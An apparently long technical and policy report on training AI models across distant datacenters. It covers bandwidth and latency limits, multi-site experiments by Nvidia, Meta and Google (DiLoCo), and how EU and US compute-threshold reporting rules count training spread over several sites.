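
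### A model with one trillion weights

At 16 bits per weight, the gradient of a model with one trillion weights is 16 terabits. The table shows how long different links would take to send it.

| Bandwidth | Time to send one gradient |
|---|---|
| 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 160 seconds |
| 3.2 terabits per second | 5 seconds |
| 67 terabits per second | 0.24 seconds |
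| 111.2 terabits per second, as between WhiteFiber's two sites | 0.14 seconds |

If a step takes 4.8 seconds to compute, the 67-terabit-per-second link, which three fibre pairs can carry, just meets the 5% target. If the transfer overlaps with a 3.2-second backward pass, 5 terabits per second is enough, and seven wavelengths on a single pair can carry that. Putting the sites 1,000 km apart would add 0.005 seconds to any row of the table.

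At 5 gigabits per second, synchronous training is impractical at any distance, because a run of a million steps would take about a century. To keep communication down to 5% of the time, each site would have to compute for about 18 hours between exchanges, and the training would no longer be synchronous. Epoch AI calculates that an ordinary business internet connection, with a bandwidth of 10 gigabits per second and a delay of 100 milliseconds, could send the gradient of a model with only 560 million weights in one second.

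### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

In 2025, Nvidia trained Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion weights, across two Oracle datacenters about 1,000 km apart. It first trained the model on 3,072 GPUs in Chicago, then on 1,536 GPUs there and 1,536 in Ashburn, Virginia. The two-site run reached more than 96% of the speed of the single-site run. The GPUs performed useful calculations at 49% of their peak speed, compared with 51% in Chicago alone.

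The engineers used a hierarchical all-reduce, split the exchange between the sites into chunks and overlapped it with computation. Each site kept its own copy of the optimiser state, so the sites did not have to send it to each other.

A signal took 21 milliseconds to travel between the sites and back, about twice the 10-millisecond minimum for 1,000 km of fibre. The cable probably took a long detour, and equipment along the way may have added delay. If signals in Epoch AI's ring also took twice as long as the calculation assumes, the exchange would take about 240 milliseconds and use the entire allowance.

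The test is good evidence that 1,000 km need not slow training much, but it is weaker evidence about frontier runs. Nvidia didn't publish the link's bandwidth, the batch size or the length of the training run, so outsiders can't work out how much spare time each step had for communication. The cluster was also less than a fifth of the size of the one that trained Llama 3.1 405B. A smaller cluster takes longer to process the same batch, so it has more time to exchange data while it computes. Nvidia sells the GPUs and network equipment for such systems, so it had an interest in a good result.

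Inam and colleagues emulated two datacenters with almost the same delay, a 22-millisecond round trip, and got a much worse result. Their model had only 82 million weights, making it about 4,000 times smaller than Nvidia's, but each batch took between 5 and 11 seconds because the gradient was 312 megabytes and the link carried only about 800 megabits per second.

The delay partly caused the low bandwidth. At 800 megabits per second, a sender transmits only about 2.2 megabytes during one 22-millisecond round trip. If the software allows no more than that in transit before the receiver acknowledges it, a longer cable lowers the usable bandwidth even when the fibre has spare capacity. Inam and colleagues attribute the 800-megabit limit to the delay, although they don't explain the mechanism. A developer can avoid this by allowing more data in transit or opening more connections.

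### Meta's measurements and simulations

Li and colleagues measured the effect of distance more directly. They connected two GPU clusters through spools of up to 500 km of fibre, so the signals physically travelled that far. They timed transfers from one GPU to another and all-reduces among 16 GPUs, eight in each cluster, using messages of 8 megabytes to 2 gigabytes.

In nearly every case, the time rose linearly with distance. The exception was the 2-gigabyte all-reduce, which the team had to tune by hand beyond 100 km because the GPUs had too little spare memory for the buffers it needed. Large messages also used the link much more efficiently than small ones. The table shows why for a 400-gigabit-per-second port sending over 500 km. Its figures are calculated, assuming that the sender waits for each message to arrive before starting the next.

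| Message | Time to send | Signal delay | Share of the port's speed used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 MB | 0.16 ms | 2.5 ms | 6% |
| 32 MB | 0.64 ms | 2.5 ms | 20% |
| 256 MB | 5.1 ms | 2.5 ms | 67% |
| 2 GB | 40 ms | 2.5 ms | 94% |

These tests timed individual exchanges. In the simulated training job on 100,000 GPUs, the longest delay (1,000 microseconds, or about 200 km of fibre) made a training step only 7% to 10% longer when no packets were lost.

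Li and colleagues also simulated two layouts of about 8,000 GPUs in two buildings. The first had 16 pipeline stages and 128 groups sharing data-parallel work, and the longest delay slowed it only modestly. The second had two pipeline stages and 1,024 groups. With data parallelism between the buildings, its steps became several times as long, despite the same number of GPUs and the same link length.

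Two features of the second layout caused the slowdown. Its chips performed 62 exchanges per step, because each pipeline stage held 31 layers and Meta's software fetches the weights and sends the gradients separately for each layer. Each exchange also passed data around a ring of 1,024 GPUs, so a layer with a gigabyte of gradients would be cut into pieces of about a megabyte. A 400-gigabit port sends a megabyte in 20 microseconds, but the signal then takes 1,000 microseconds to reach the other building.

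How much time this wastes depends on how many stages of the ring have to wait. The 62 exchanges would add 62 milliseconds to a step if each waited for only one crossing, and more than a minute if every stage of every ring waited for one.

Large data-parallel groups also reduced the benefit of Meta's layout optimiser. For the 100,000-GPU job, it chose layouts with fewer pipeline stages but larger groups, so its gain of up to 8% shrank to about 1% when the delay was 1,000 microseconds.

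### Why the results differ

The table compares the main cases. The delays are one-way except where it says otherwise.

| Case | Type of evidence | Delay | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 23 sites | Calculation | 24 ms around the ring | 5% slower, plus the cost of a large batch |
| Nvidia's two sites | Real training over a real link | 21 ms round trip | Less than 4% slower |
| Meta's job on 100,000 GPUs | Simulation | 1 ms | 7% slower with data parallelism |
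| Meta's rings of 1,024 GPUs | Simulation | 1 ms | Several times slower |
| Inam and colleagues | Emulation | 22 ms round trip | 5 to 11 s per batch for a tiny model |

Nvidia's signals took about ten times as long to travel between sites as those in Meta's simulations, yet the training slowed down less, probably mainly because of the hierarchical exchange. In the layouts Meta simulated, the chips fetched weights from the other building for every layer, while Nvidia's sites exchanged only sums of gradients. Meta's hierarchical method also keeps that fetching inside each building, but Li and colleagues didn't report testing it with long delays, so it isn't clear how much of the slowdown it would have removed.

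Overlapping communication with computation explains much of the rest. How much of the delay this can hide depends on how long each training step takes, so the same link could suit a small cluster but slow down a large one.

The effect of distance on a run can therefore be hard to predict, because it also depends on how the work is arranged. Two engineers using the same two campuses and the same fibre could get results as different as Nvidia's and Meta's.

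### What fails first as distance grows

Tensor and expert parallelism, which developers already keep inside one part of a building, fail first, within a few kilometres.

Over tens or hundreds of kilometres, the next problem is software and equipment designed for short cables. Exchanging data around a large ring involves too many waits, buffers fill up, and lost packets take longer to replace. Engineers can fix much of this with hierarchical exchanges, larger messages and more data in transit. These changes take time and testing, and a developer may not discover a wrong setting until it runs a job on the full system.

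The harder problem beyond that is getting enough bandwidth. With amplifiers, fibre can carry the data as far as needed, but each additional kilometre costs money and may require another permit. At Epoch AI's prices, a 6-petabit cable costs about $60,000 per kilometre before equipment, or $60 million for 1,000 km. A frontier developer can afford that, but a small company renting chips in two cloud regions usually can't.

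Signal delay is the last factor to limit the distance between synchronous sites, provided that steps are long and the chips rarely wait. Microsoft's two Fairwater sites are about 1,100 km apart, and a run with 5-second steps could tolerate about 45 waits per step over a direct fibre between them. It could tolerate about 20 if the cable took as long a detour as Nvidia's seems to have taken. A well-designed synchronous run needs fewer than 20.

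This margin could shrink as clusters get faster. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer in 2025 that long-distance training gets harder every year because larger models have to exchange more data. Developers can buy more bandwidth to carry larger gradients, but that doesn't make the signal travel faster through ordinary fibre. If a cluster becomes twice as fast, it finishes the same batch in half the time, so the delay doubles relative to the computing time. Unless developers can keep increasing the batch size or find more computation to overlap with the delay, the longest practical distance will fall.

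## What changes when sites synchronise less often?

A developer whose link between sites can't carry a gradient at every step can use low-communication training instead of buying a faster link. Each site still trains synchronously across its own chips, but if the sites combine their copies of the model only once every 100 steps, the traffic between them falls about a hundredfold. Signal delay also hardly matters, because the sites rarely wait for it. However, the resulting model is not quite the same as the one synchronous training would have produced.

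### Combining copies that have drifted apart

The best-known method is DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), which researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published in 2023. If M sites start from the same weights and each trains alone for H steps, the update is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_start, Δ)

Here θ_start is the shared starting weights, θ_m is the weights at site m after its H steps, and Δ is the average change across the sites. DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and passes it to a second optimiser, OuterOpt, which updates the shared weights to θ_new. Every site then starts its next H steps from θ_new.

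Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and after 100 steps it is 0.80 at site A and 0.90 at site B. The changes are 0.20 and 0.10, so the average change, Δ, is 0.15. Simple averaging would set the weight to 0.85. DiLoCo's second optimiser also has momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds. If those rounds also lowered this weight, the new value may end up below 0.85. In the DiLoCo experiments, using this optimiser produced much better models than simple averaging.

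Sites send less data when they synchronise less often. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, with steps of about six seconds, sites that synchronise every 100 steps train for ten minutes before each has to send 812 gigabytes. This takes 65 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits per second, and if the chips stop and wait, the run takes 11% longer. INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers and small firms trained across three continents, also alternated between training and synchronising. According to Epoch AI, its machines trained separately for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising.

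Google's next version, Streaming DiLoCo, removed most of the waiting. It divides the weights into fragments and synchronises them at different times while the chips continue to train. In the Llama example, spreading the 812 gigabytes over the whole ten minutes would require only 11 gigabits per second. The sites still had to keep pace with each other, so a failure or a slow site could delay the others.

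### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

In April 2026, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, described a version in which no site waits for another. They call each independent group of chips a learner. A learner runs ordinary data-parallel training on its own share of the data, and a separate program, the synchroniser, combines the learners' weights. In their experiments the model has 24 fragments, and one cycle works as follows:

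1. After every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since its last update.
2. The synchroniser turns to the next fragment. It needs a report from only one learner, but waits up to about one more step for others.
3. It collects that fragment from the learners that reported, and gives more weight to those that processed more data.
4. It applies the outer update and sends the new fragment to all the learners. Each one overwrites its own version about two steps after the exchange began, and never stops training.

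One fragment goes through this process at every step, so each part of the model is synchronised once every 24 steps.

The third step weights each learner by tokens × (tokens / training steps). A learner that processed 2,000 tokens in two training steps gets a weight of 2,000 × 1,000 = 2 million. If another learner lost half its chips and processed only 1,000 tokens in two steps, its weight is 1,000 × 500 = 500,000, a quarter as much. It gets less weight because it processed fewer tokens and its smaller batches made its gradients noisier.

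The synchroniser runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips and is split into one part per learner. If a learner disappears, the synchroniser gives it a weight of zero. A learner that has been away for a long time copies its state from a healthy one, which keeps training while it sends the data.

The short wait in the second step was essential. The team trained a model with 2 billion weights on two generations of Google's chips at once, so the learners ran at different speeds. When the synchroniser waited for all eight learners, the chips spent 84% of their time on useful work. When it proceeded after a single learner reported, useful time rose to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With the extra wait, useful time stayed at 100% and the score recovered to 37.0.

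### What Google ran and what it simulated

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), Google's public announcement of the method, presents real and simulated results side by side. It labels them correctly, but press summaries could easily merge them.

| Result | How Google obtained it | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Training across four US regions at about the speed of one datacenter | Real run over 2–5 gigabits per second | 12 billion weights |
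| 0.84 against 198 gigabits per second needed between eight sites | Simulation | 5 billion weights |
| 88% against 58% of time spent on useful work | Simulation of 1.2 million failing chips | Not tied to a model |
| Benchmark scores close to those of data parallelism | Real training, some of it with simulated failures | Up to 9 billion weights |

The real long-distance run had three learners in the West, two in the South, two in the Great Plains and one in the Midwest. Its steps took about as long as when all eight learners were in one datacenter. Google published the run's speed but no benchmark scores, so the run is good evidence that the communication works but little evidence about the quality of the resulting model.

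Douillard also claims that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. The technical paper puts the speedup at more than 10 to 20 times and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the team made no effort to obtain more than the minimum available bandwidth. A developer that planned to train synchronously would build a faster link first.

The simulation compares the bandwidth that data parallelism and Decoupled DiLoCo each need to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, with one-second steps. It seems fair to data parallelism. A 16-bit gradient for 5 billion weights is 80 gigabits, and each link in a ring of eight sites has to carry 1.75 times that, or 140 gigabits. At 198 gigabits per second the transfer takes 0.71 seconds, which meets the target only if most of it overlaps with the backward pass.

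Exchanging fragments less often gives about a 60-fold saving, and compressing each exchanged number from 16 bits to 4 gives the remaining factor of four. On a model with 2 billion weights, compressing to 4 bits raised the error on held-out data by only 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

For a model this small, even 198 gigabits per second is only a quarter of what one wavelength on a fibre can carry. The saving matters more for larger models. If the requirements grow in proportion to the number of weights, eight sites training a trillion-weight model with five-second steps would need about 8 terabits per second for data parallelism and 34 gigabits per second for Decoupled DiLoCo. A frontier developer can buy either link, but one with enough capacity for Decoupled DiLoCo may already exist between the sites.

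The failure simulation assumed that each chip fails once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. The 58% figure is for data parallelism that drops the failed group of chips and continues, as Google did with Gemini 2.5. The announcement's chart shows data parallelism at 27%, which is the paper's figure for a system that can't continue with fewer chips. The chart therefore makes the new method look better than it does against Google's existing practice.

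Splitting the chips into eight learners helps because each failure interrupts only one learner. The paper's rule of thumb is that a system with M learners loses about the same share of its time as a single system with M times fewer chips. In the simulation, eight learners on 1.2 million chips spend 88% of their time on useful work, the same as one synchronous system on 150,000 chips.

Google's simulation assumed a high failure rate. Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, or one failure per GPU every 3.4 years. At Meta's rate, a cluster of 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as Google's simulated cluster of 350,000. The closest size in Google's table is 300,000 chips, where training with eight learners spent 96% of its time on useful work, compared with 80% for data parallelism. The gap is smaller than in the headline comparison but would still amount to several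 weeks in a long run.

### The cost in quality

From the second step after an exchange, each site computes corrections for a slightly different copy of the model. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (July 2026) explains that the copies diverge further when sites take more steps between exchanges, so their average is a poorer guide to how the shared model should change.

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (June 2026) tested less frequent synchronisation on eight machines with slow connections. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 18.65 with 100 steps between exchanges to 22.67 with 500 and 28.17 with 1,000. The chips spent more of their time computing when exchanges were rarer, so the developer gets more steps per day, but each step improves the model less. With 16 machines instead of eight and the same total batch, perplexity rose from 18.65 to 19.99.

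The original DiLoCo researchers reported only a small loss at 500 steps, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. Google's choice of 24 steps is cautious by comparison. The table gives the average benchmark scores that Douillard, Rush and colleagues measured without simulated failures, for eight learners and for data parallelism.

| Weights | Training tokens | Text: data parallelism | Text: Decoupled DiLoCo | Images: data parallelism | Images: Decoupled DiLoCo |
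|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 2 billion | 1.3 trillion | 64.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 5 billion | 1 trillion | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The text scores are nearly the same throughout. The paper also claims a match on image tasks, which slightly overstates the result for the shorter runs, where data parallelism did better on 18 of the 21 image comparisons across the three model sizes. In the longer runs, the difference disappeared or reversed. Frontier runs use far more tokens than any of these, so the trend is encouraging for the method if it continues.

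Scores were less consistent after further training (post-training), which was identical for the 5-billion-weight models. The Decoupled DiLoCo model scored 18.6 on a knowledge test, against 21.4 for the data-parallel model, but 35.4 against 23.8 on school mathematics. Such large differences in both directions suggest that the tests are noisy at this size. The paper also cites another group's finding that a version of DiLoCo was worse than data parallelism even before post-training.

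More learners make the problem harder. The team found that the changes from different learners are almost at right angles to each other, so averaging them partly cancels them out. If M such changes each have length R, their average has a length of about

R / √M

With 16 learners, the average of their changes is only a quarter as long as each learner's change, so the shared model barely changes. The team therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and multiplies the results. This helped, but the 2-billion-weight model still scored 33.6 on image tasks with 16 learners, compared with 37.6 with eight. Douillard, Rush and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with larger models and longer training.

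Epoch AI drew a less favorable rule from an earlier study of DiLoCo, in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as training with 1.5 times less computing. Extended to other numbers of sites, this gives

extra computing factor = 1.5^(log₈ M)

By this rule, two sites would need about 14% more computing to match a single site, and the 23 sites in Epoch AI's imagined 10-gigawatt run would need about 84% more. The network for synchronous training between those 23 sites would probably cost no more than a few per cent of what the buildings and chips cost. If the rule is roughly right, a developer that can afford fibre should use it. Google's newer results suggest that the loss at eight sites is smaller than the rule predicts, and perhaps zero in long runs, but nobody has published a comparison with 23 sites.

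The experiments are small compared with frontier training runs, which limits how much they can settle. The Google quality test that used the most computing trained a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. At roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, that took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took more than a thousand times as much. The largest low-communication pretraining run in these sources is probably Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights. According to Epoch AI, the network that trained it was running at about 1/300 of the speed of a frontier datacenter in December 2025. No developer has publicly shown that a frontier model trained this way matches one trained synchronously.

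The method may still appeal to a large developer for reasons other than bandwidth. In one experiment, Google's team started with four learners and added up to twelve more for part of the run, to simulate chips at other sites becoming free at night. Training took 38% less time than with four learners throughout, with no loss in benchmark scores. The same extra chips cut data-parallel training time by 20%, and smaller additions made it slower than adding none, because the whole system had to reorganise each time. A developer with idle chips in several regions, some of them old, could use them without building a new link. And since a failure stops only one learner, splitting the run might be worthwhile even on a single campus.

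### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Some parts of a modern training run can easily be split between sites without changing the mathematics. In reinforcement learning, one group of chips uses the current model to generate attempts at tasks. A grader scores the attempts, and another group of chips, the trainer, uses the scores to update the weights. The trainer sends the new weights to the generating chips for the next round. The trainer's chips exchange gradients among themselves, so a developer would normally keep them together, but the generating chips can be at another site.

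*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, moves the weights. Generating attempts can take more than 90% of the time, so most of the work can be done at another site. The tasks and attempts are small enough to send easily. The weights of a large model can total several terabytes, but the trainer sends them only every few minutes to tens of minutes.

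They tested this across two datacenters with a model of 9 billion weights. The first datacenter had 16 GPUs for training, and the second had 8 for generating, arranged as four copies of the model. Each machine had a 200-gigabit connection to the other site. They compared two ways of sending the weights:

- In ByteDance's earlier system, all four copies fetched the weights over the long link at once. Each GPU waited 7.8 seconds, in a round that took 68 seconds in total.
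- With TensorHub, one copy fetched the weights over the long link in 2.5 seconds and the other three got them from inside their own datacenter, waiting 0.45 seconds. The round took 60 seconds.

The remaining wait came from that first copy. When TensorHub placed the incoming weights in ordinary memory while the GPUs kept working, the first copy paused for only 0.21 seconds to load them. In total, the generating GPUs spent up to 19 times less time waiting than with the earlier system.

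The test used 24 GPUs and a small model, and Ye and colleagues did not publish the distance between the datacenters. Their test with a trillion weights used a model made by duplicating the layers of a smaller one, and it did not run across sites. ByteDance uses TensorHub in production. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, sending one copy every ten minutes would take about 27 gigabits per second on average, less than 1% of the 5 terabits per second that synchronous pretraining of the same model would need.

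Developers can reduce the waiting further by letting the generating chips use slightly old weights. Epoch AI describes runs in which the generators are two to five updates behind the trainer, so they can download the next version while they work. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights from the startup Prime Intellect, was trained this way using more than 800 machines across the internet. The generating machines used four times as much computing as the training machines. Epoch AI considered it the largest decentralised reinforcement learning run as of December 2025, though it used far less computing than frontier developers use.

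Another option is to send fewer weights. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The software leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. The smallest adapters are a few megabytes, so the trainer can pass them to generating machines through shared file storage. Dirhoussi used separate machines and did not test the method between regions, but a few megabytes would cross even an ordinary internet connection in under a second. An adapter this small can't change the model as much as full training can, which limits the method to some kinds of improvement.

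Generating synthetic data takes the least communication of all. Each site needs one copy of the finished model and returns only text. A trillion tokens of English text is about 4 terabytes, which a link of 5 gigabits per second can carry in less than two hours, only about twice the time it takes to send one trillion-weight gradient. A developer could generate data at many distant sites, probably over their existing connections, and pretrain on it at one campus.

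## Do reporting rules count the model, the facility or the customer?

When a developer trains a model across several sites, how much a regulator learns depends on whether the rule counts the model, the facility or the customer. The main rules in force set thresholds for the model. Governments and researchers have also proposed thresholds for facilities, and duties triggered by how much computing a cloud customer buys, but most of those rules have lapsed or never took effect.

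### The EU's cumulative count

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Above that, the law presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) is as capable as the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk". Its provider then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from cyberattack. Llama 3.1 405B is at about four times the threshold.

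The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do the count. They don't bind companies or courts, but the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act and says it will base its enforcement on them.

The general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data that isn't public. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computing for all 100. If it makes a model by averaging or merging several sets of weights, it counts the computing that trained each set. A developer using DiLoCo therefore has to add up the computing done at every site.

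Some computing stays out of the total:

- generating synthetic data that anyone can download
- evaluating the model
- experiments that only taught the researchers something
- training the larger model used in distillation
- training the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning

The guidelines don't mention the attempts themselves, but the general rule seems to include them. That could matter a lot, because ByteDance found that attempts can take up most of the time in reinforcement learning.

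Developers can estimate the total from their hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the duration in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip and U is the share of that peak the chips reach on average. Meta used 16,000 H100 GPUs for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. The Commission puts an H100's peak at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. If the GPUs averaged 40% of that peak, the total was about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

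The formula has no term for location. When the number of chips changes during a run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results, and it can do the same for each site. If Meta had put 10,000 of the GPUs on one campus and 6,000 on another, the two would have contributed about 2.5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the total would have been the same.

The second method uses the model instead of the chips. For many dense models,

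C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. Llama 3.1 405B has 406 billion weights and learned from roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who knew only those two numbers could check the developer's figure without knowing where any of the chips were.

The estimate has to be accurate to within 30%, in the developer's best judgement. A developer that honestly expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore end up using 1.17 × 10^25. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before pretraining begins, because they have to reserve the chips in advance. If the estimate is over the trigger, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is under, the developer has to keep monitoring the total while it develops the model.

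The notification gives the FLOP total to two significant figures and explains how the developer calculated it. The guidelines don't call for a list of sites. The Commission can demand further information later, but the notification alone wouldn't show whether the training took place on one campus or several.

The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company that pays another to develop the model and then releases it is the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, though the Commission would decide case by case.

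A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, and the model is already in the systemic-risk class, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

A provider can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP isn't among the most advanced, but the provider has the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

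These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, shows that the 2026 amendments mostly postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment software.

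In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission had made no commitment, although a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relied on an internal note. The threshold appears to be unchanged.

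*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the trigger to 10^26 and gives a doubling time of about six months for the computing used to train frontier models. At that rate, growth in training compute would offset the tenfold increase in about 20 months.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The threshold does not depend on where the chips are, so operations at several sites count towards one total.

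California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the state's count could be smaller than the EU's. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 FLOP on pretraining, 1 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 on generating private training data. By the Commission's method, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. If California's regulators left out the data generation, the total would be 9 × 10^25, just below the state's threshold.

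A developer comes under California's law when it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But the law doesn't require a developer to announce that it has passed 10^26, or to tell the state which datacenters it used. The EU's threshold does trigger a notification.

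New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 FLOP threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million, however few FLOP they used. The EU guidelines leave a gap here because they exclude the parent model's computing from the distilled model's total. Amendments agreed with the governor then moved the New York law closer to California's, with a $500 million revenue test for the largest developers, but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 also bases its rules on the model.

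Llama 3.1 405B would be well over the EU's threshold but under California's and New York's. A developer may therefore have to notify the European Commission about a model that neither state treats as a frontier model.

### The cluster trigger in the 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used both kinds of threshold. Its model-based threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Its facility-based threshold covered a computing cluster that met three conditions:

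1. The machines were physically in a single datacenter.
2. A data center network of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
3. Together they had a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster had to meet all three conditions, so the order didn't add the chips in one datacenter to those in another, even if a very fast link joined them. Meta's 129,000 H100s in five adjacent datacenters have a combined peak of about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP per second, but whether they were in one datacenter under the first condition would have depended on how officials interpreted "datacenter".

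The duty to report clusters applied to any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, according to the Commerce Department's summary of the order in the Federal Register (2024). This is broader than Ansari's description of it as a duty for cloud companies. A company that trained only its own models on its own chips would also have had to report. The report had to include the cluster's location and total computing power.

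President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### From FLOP per second to FLOP

Cluster speed and run size are related by time and utilisation:

run size = peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A cluster with a peak of 10^20 FLOP per second that runs at 30% of that speed for 100 days performs

10^20 × 0.3 × 8,640,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP

This is more than 2.5 times the 10^26 trigger. The table shows how large a cluster a developer would need to reach each figure in 100 days at 30% utilisation, and how long a 10^20 cluster would take.

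| Run size | Peak speed needed for 100 days | H100 GPUs | Time on a 10^20 cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 3.9 × 10^18 FLOP per second | 3,900 | 4 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 3.9 × 10^19 | 39,000 | 39 days |
| 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^20 | 101,000 | 100 days |

A developer could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP on 39,000 H100s without owning a cluster that the order would have covered. If the run lasted a year, it would need only about 10,700. A developer would need a covered cluster to reach 10^26 FLOP only if it wanted to finish the run quickly.

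The conversion also depends on numerical precision. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. At the 8-bit rate, a cluster would reach 10^20 FLOP per second with roughly 50,000 H100s instead of 101,000. The Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The order's cluster definition didn't specify a precision.

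### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed regulations to turn the order into a regular reporting system. The proposal kept the cluster speed threshold of 10^20 operations per second and raised the network speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It also removed the condition that the machines be in a single datacenter, so machines in two buildings, or possibly two cities, could count as one cluster.

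The proposal applies to machines that are "transitively connected", so if machine A is linked to B and B to C, all three belong to the same cluster even though A and C have no direct link. The proposal does not settle two questions about long links.

One question is which networks count. The department's explanation refers to networking of over 300 gigabits per second, while the proposed legal text says "data center networking". A lawyer could argue that a 1,000 km optical link between two campuses is a long-distance network rather than a data center network, even if the developer built it only for training.

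The proposal also does not specify how to measure the speed. Suppose 50,000 GPUs on each of two campuses share a link of 40 terabits per second. The whole link is 130 times faster than the limit, but each GPU's share is only 0.8 gigabits per second. If the limit applies to the whole link, almost any link a developer would build for synchronous training exceeds it. If it applies to each GPU's share, very few would.

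The Commerce proposal's model trigger was more than 10^26 operations in "any AI model training run". Its definition of a run covers any process by which a model learns from data, including pretraining and reinforcement learning, but doesn't specify whether to add successive processes together. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. California's law adds these to get 1.2 × 10^26, which is over the trigger. Under the Commerce proposal, the developer could have argued that these were two smaller runs. All the sites used in a single run would have counted, since the definition doesn't mention location.

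American companies and their foreign branches would have had to report, as would citizens, permanent residents and anyone located in the United States. Every quarter, they would have had to notify the department of any training run or cluster over the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions about security, ownership of the weights and safety tests. After reporting, a company with nothing new to declare would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. The department estimated that zero to 15 companies were over the thresholds.

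The proposal's stated purpose is to find out what American industry can supply for national defence. Its authority came from the executive order and the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry. Commerce had not finalised the text by November 2024, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The executive order was revoked two months later.

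Ansari argues that the order at least showed that reporting based on computing power is workable. The evidence is thin. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models, but the quarterly reporting system never began. Nobody found out how companies would have interpreted the cluster definition or whether they would have reported accurately.

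### A register that starts at 16 chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, published a draft treaty in 2025 with a far lower facility-based threshold. It would require clusters with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips to be registered, with other chips converted to "H100-equivalents" according to their speed. No government has adopted the draft.

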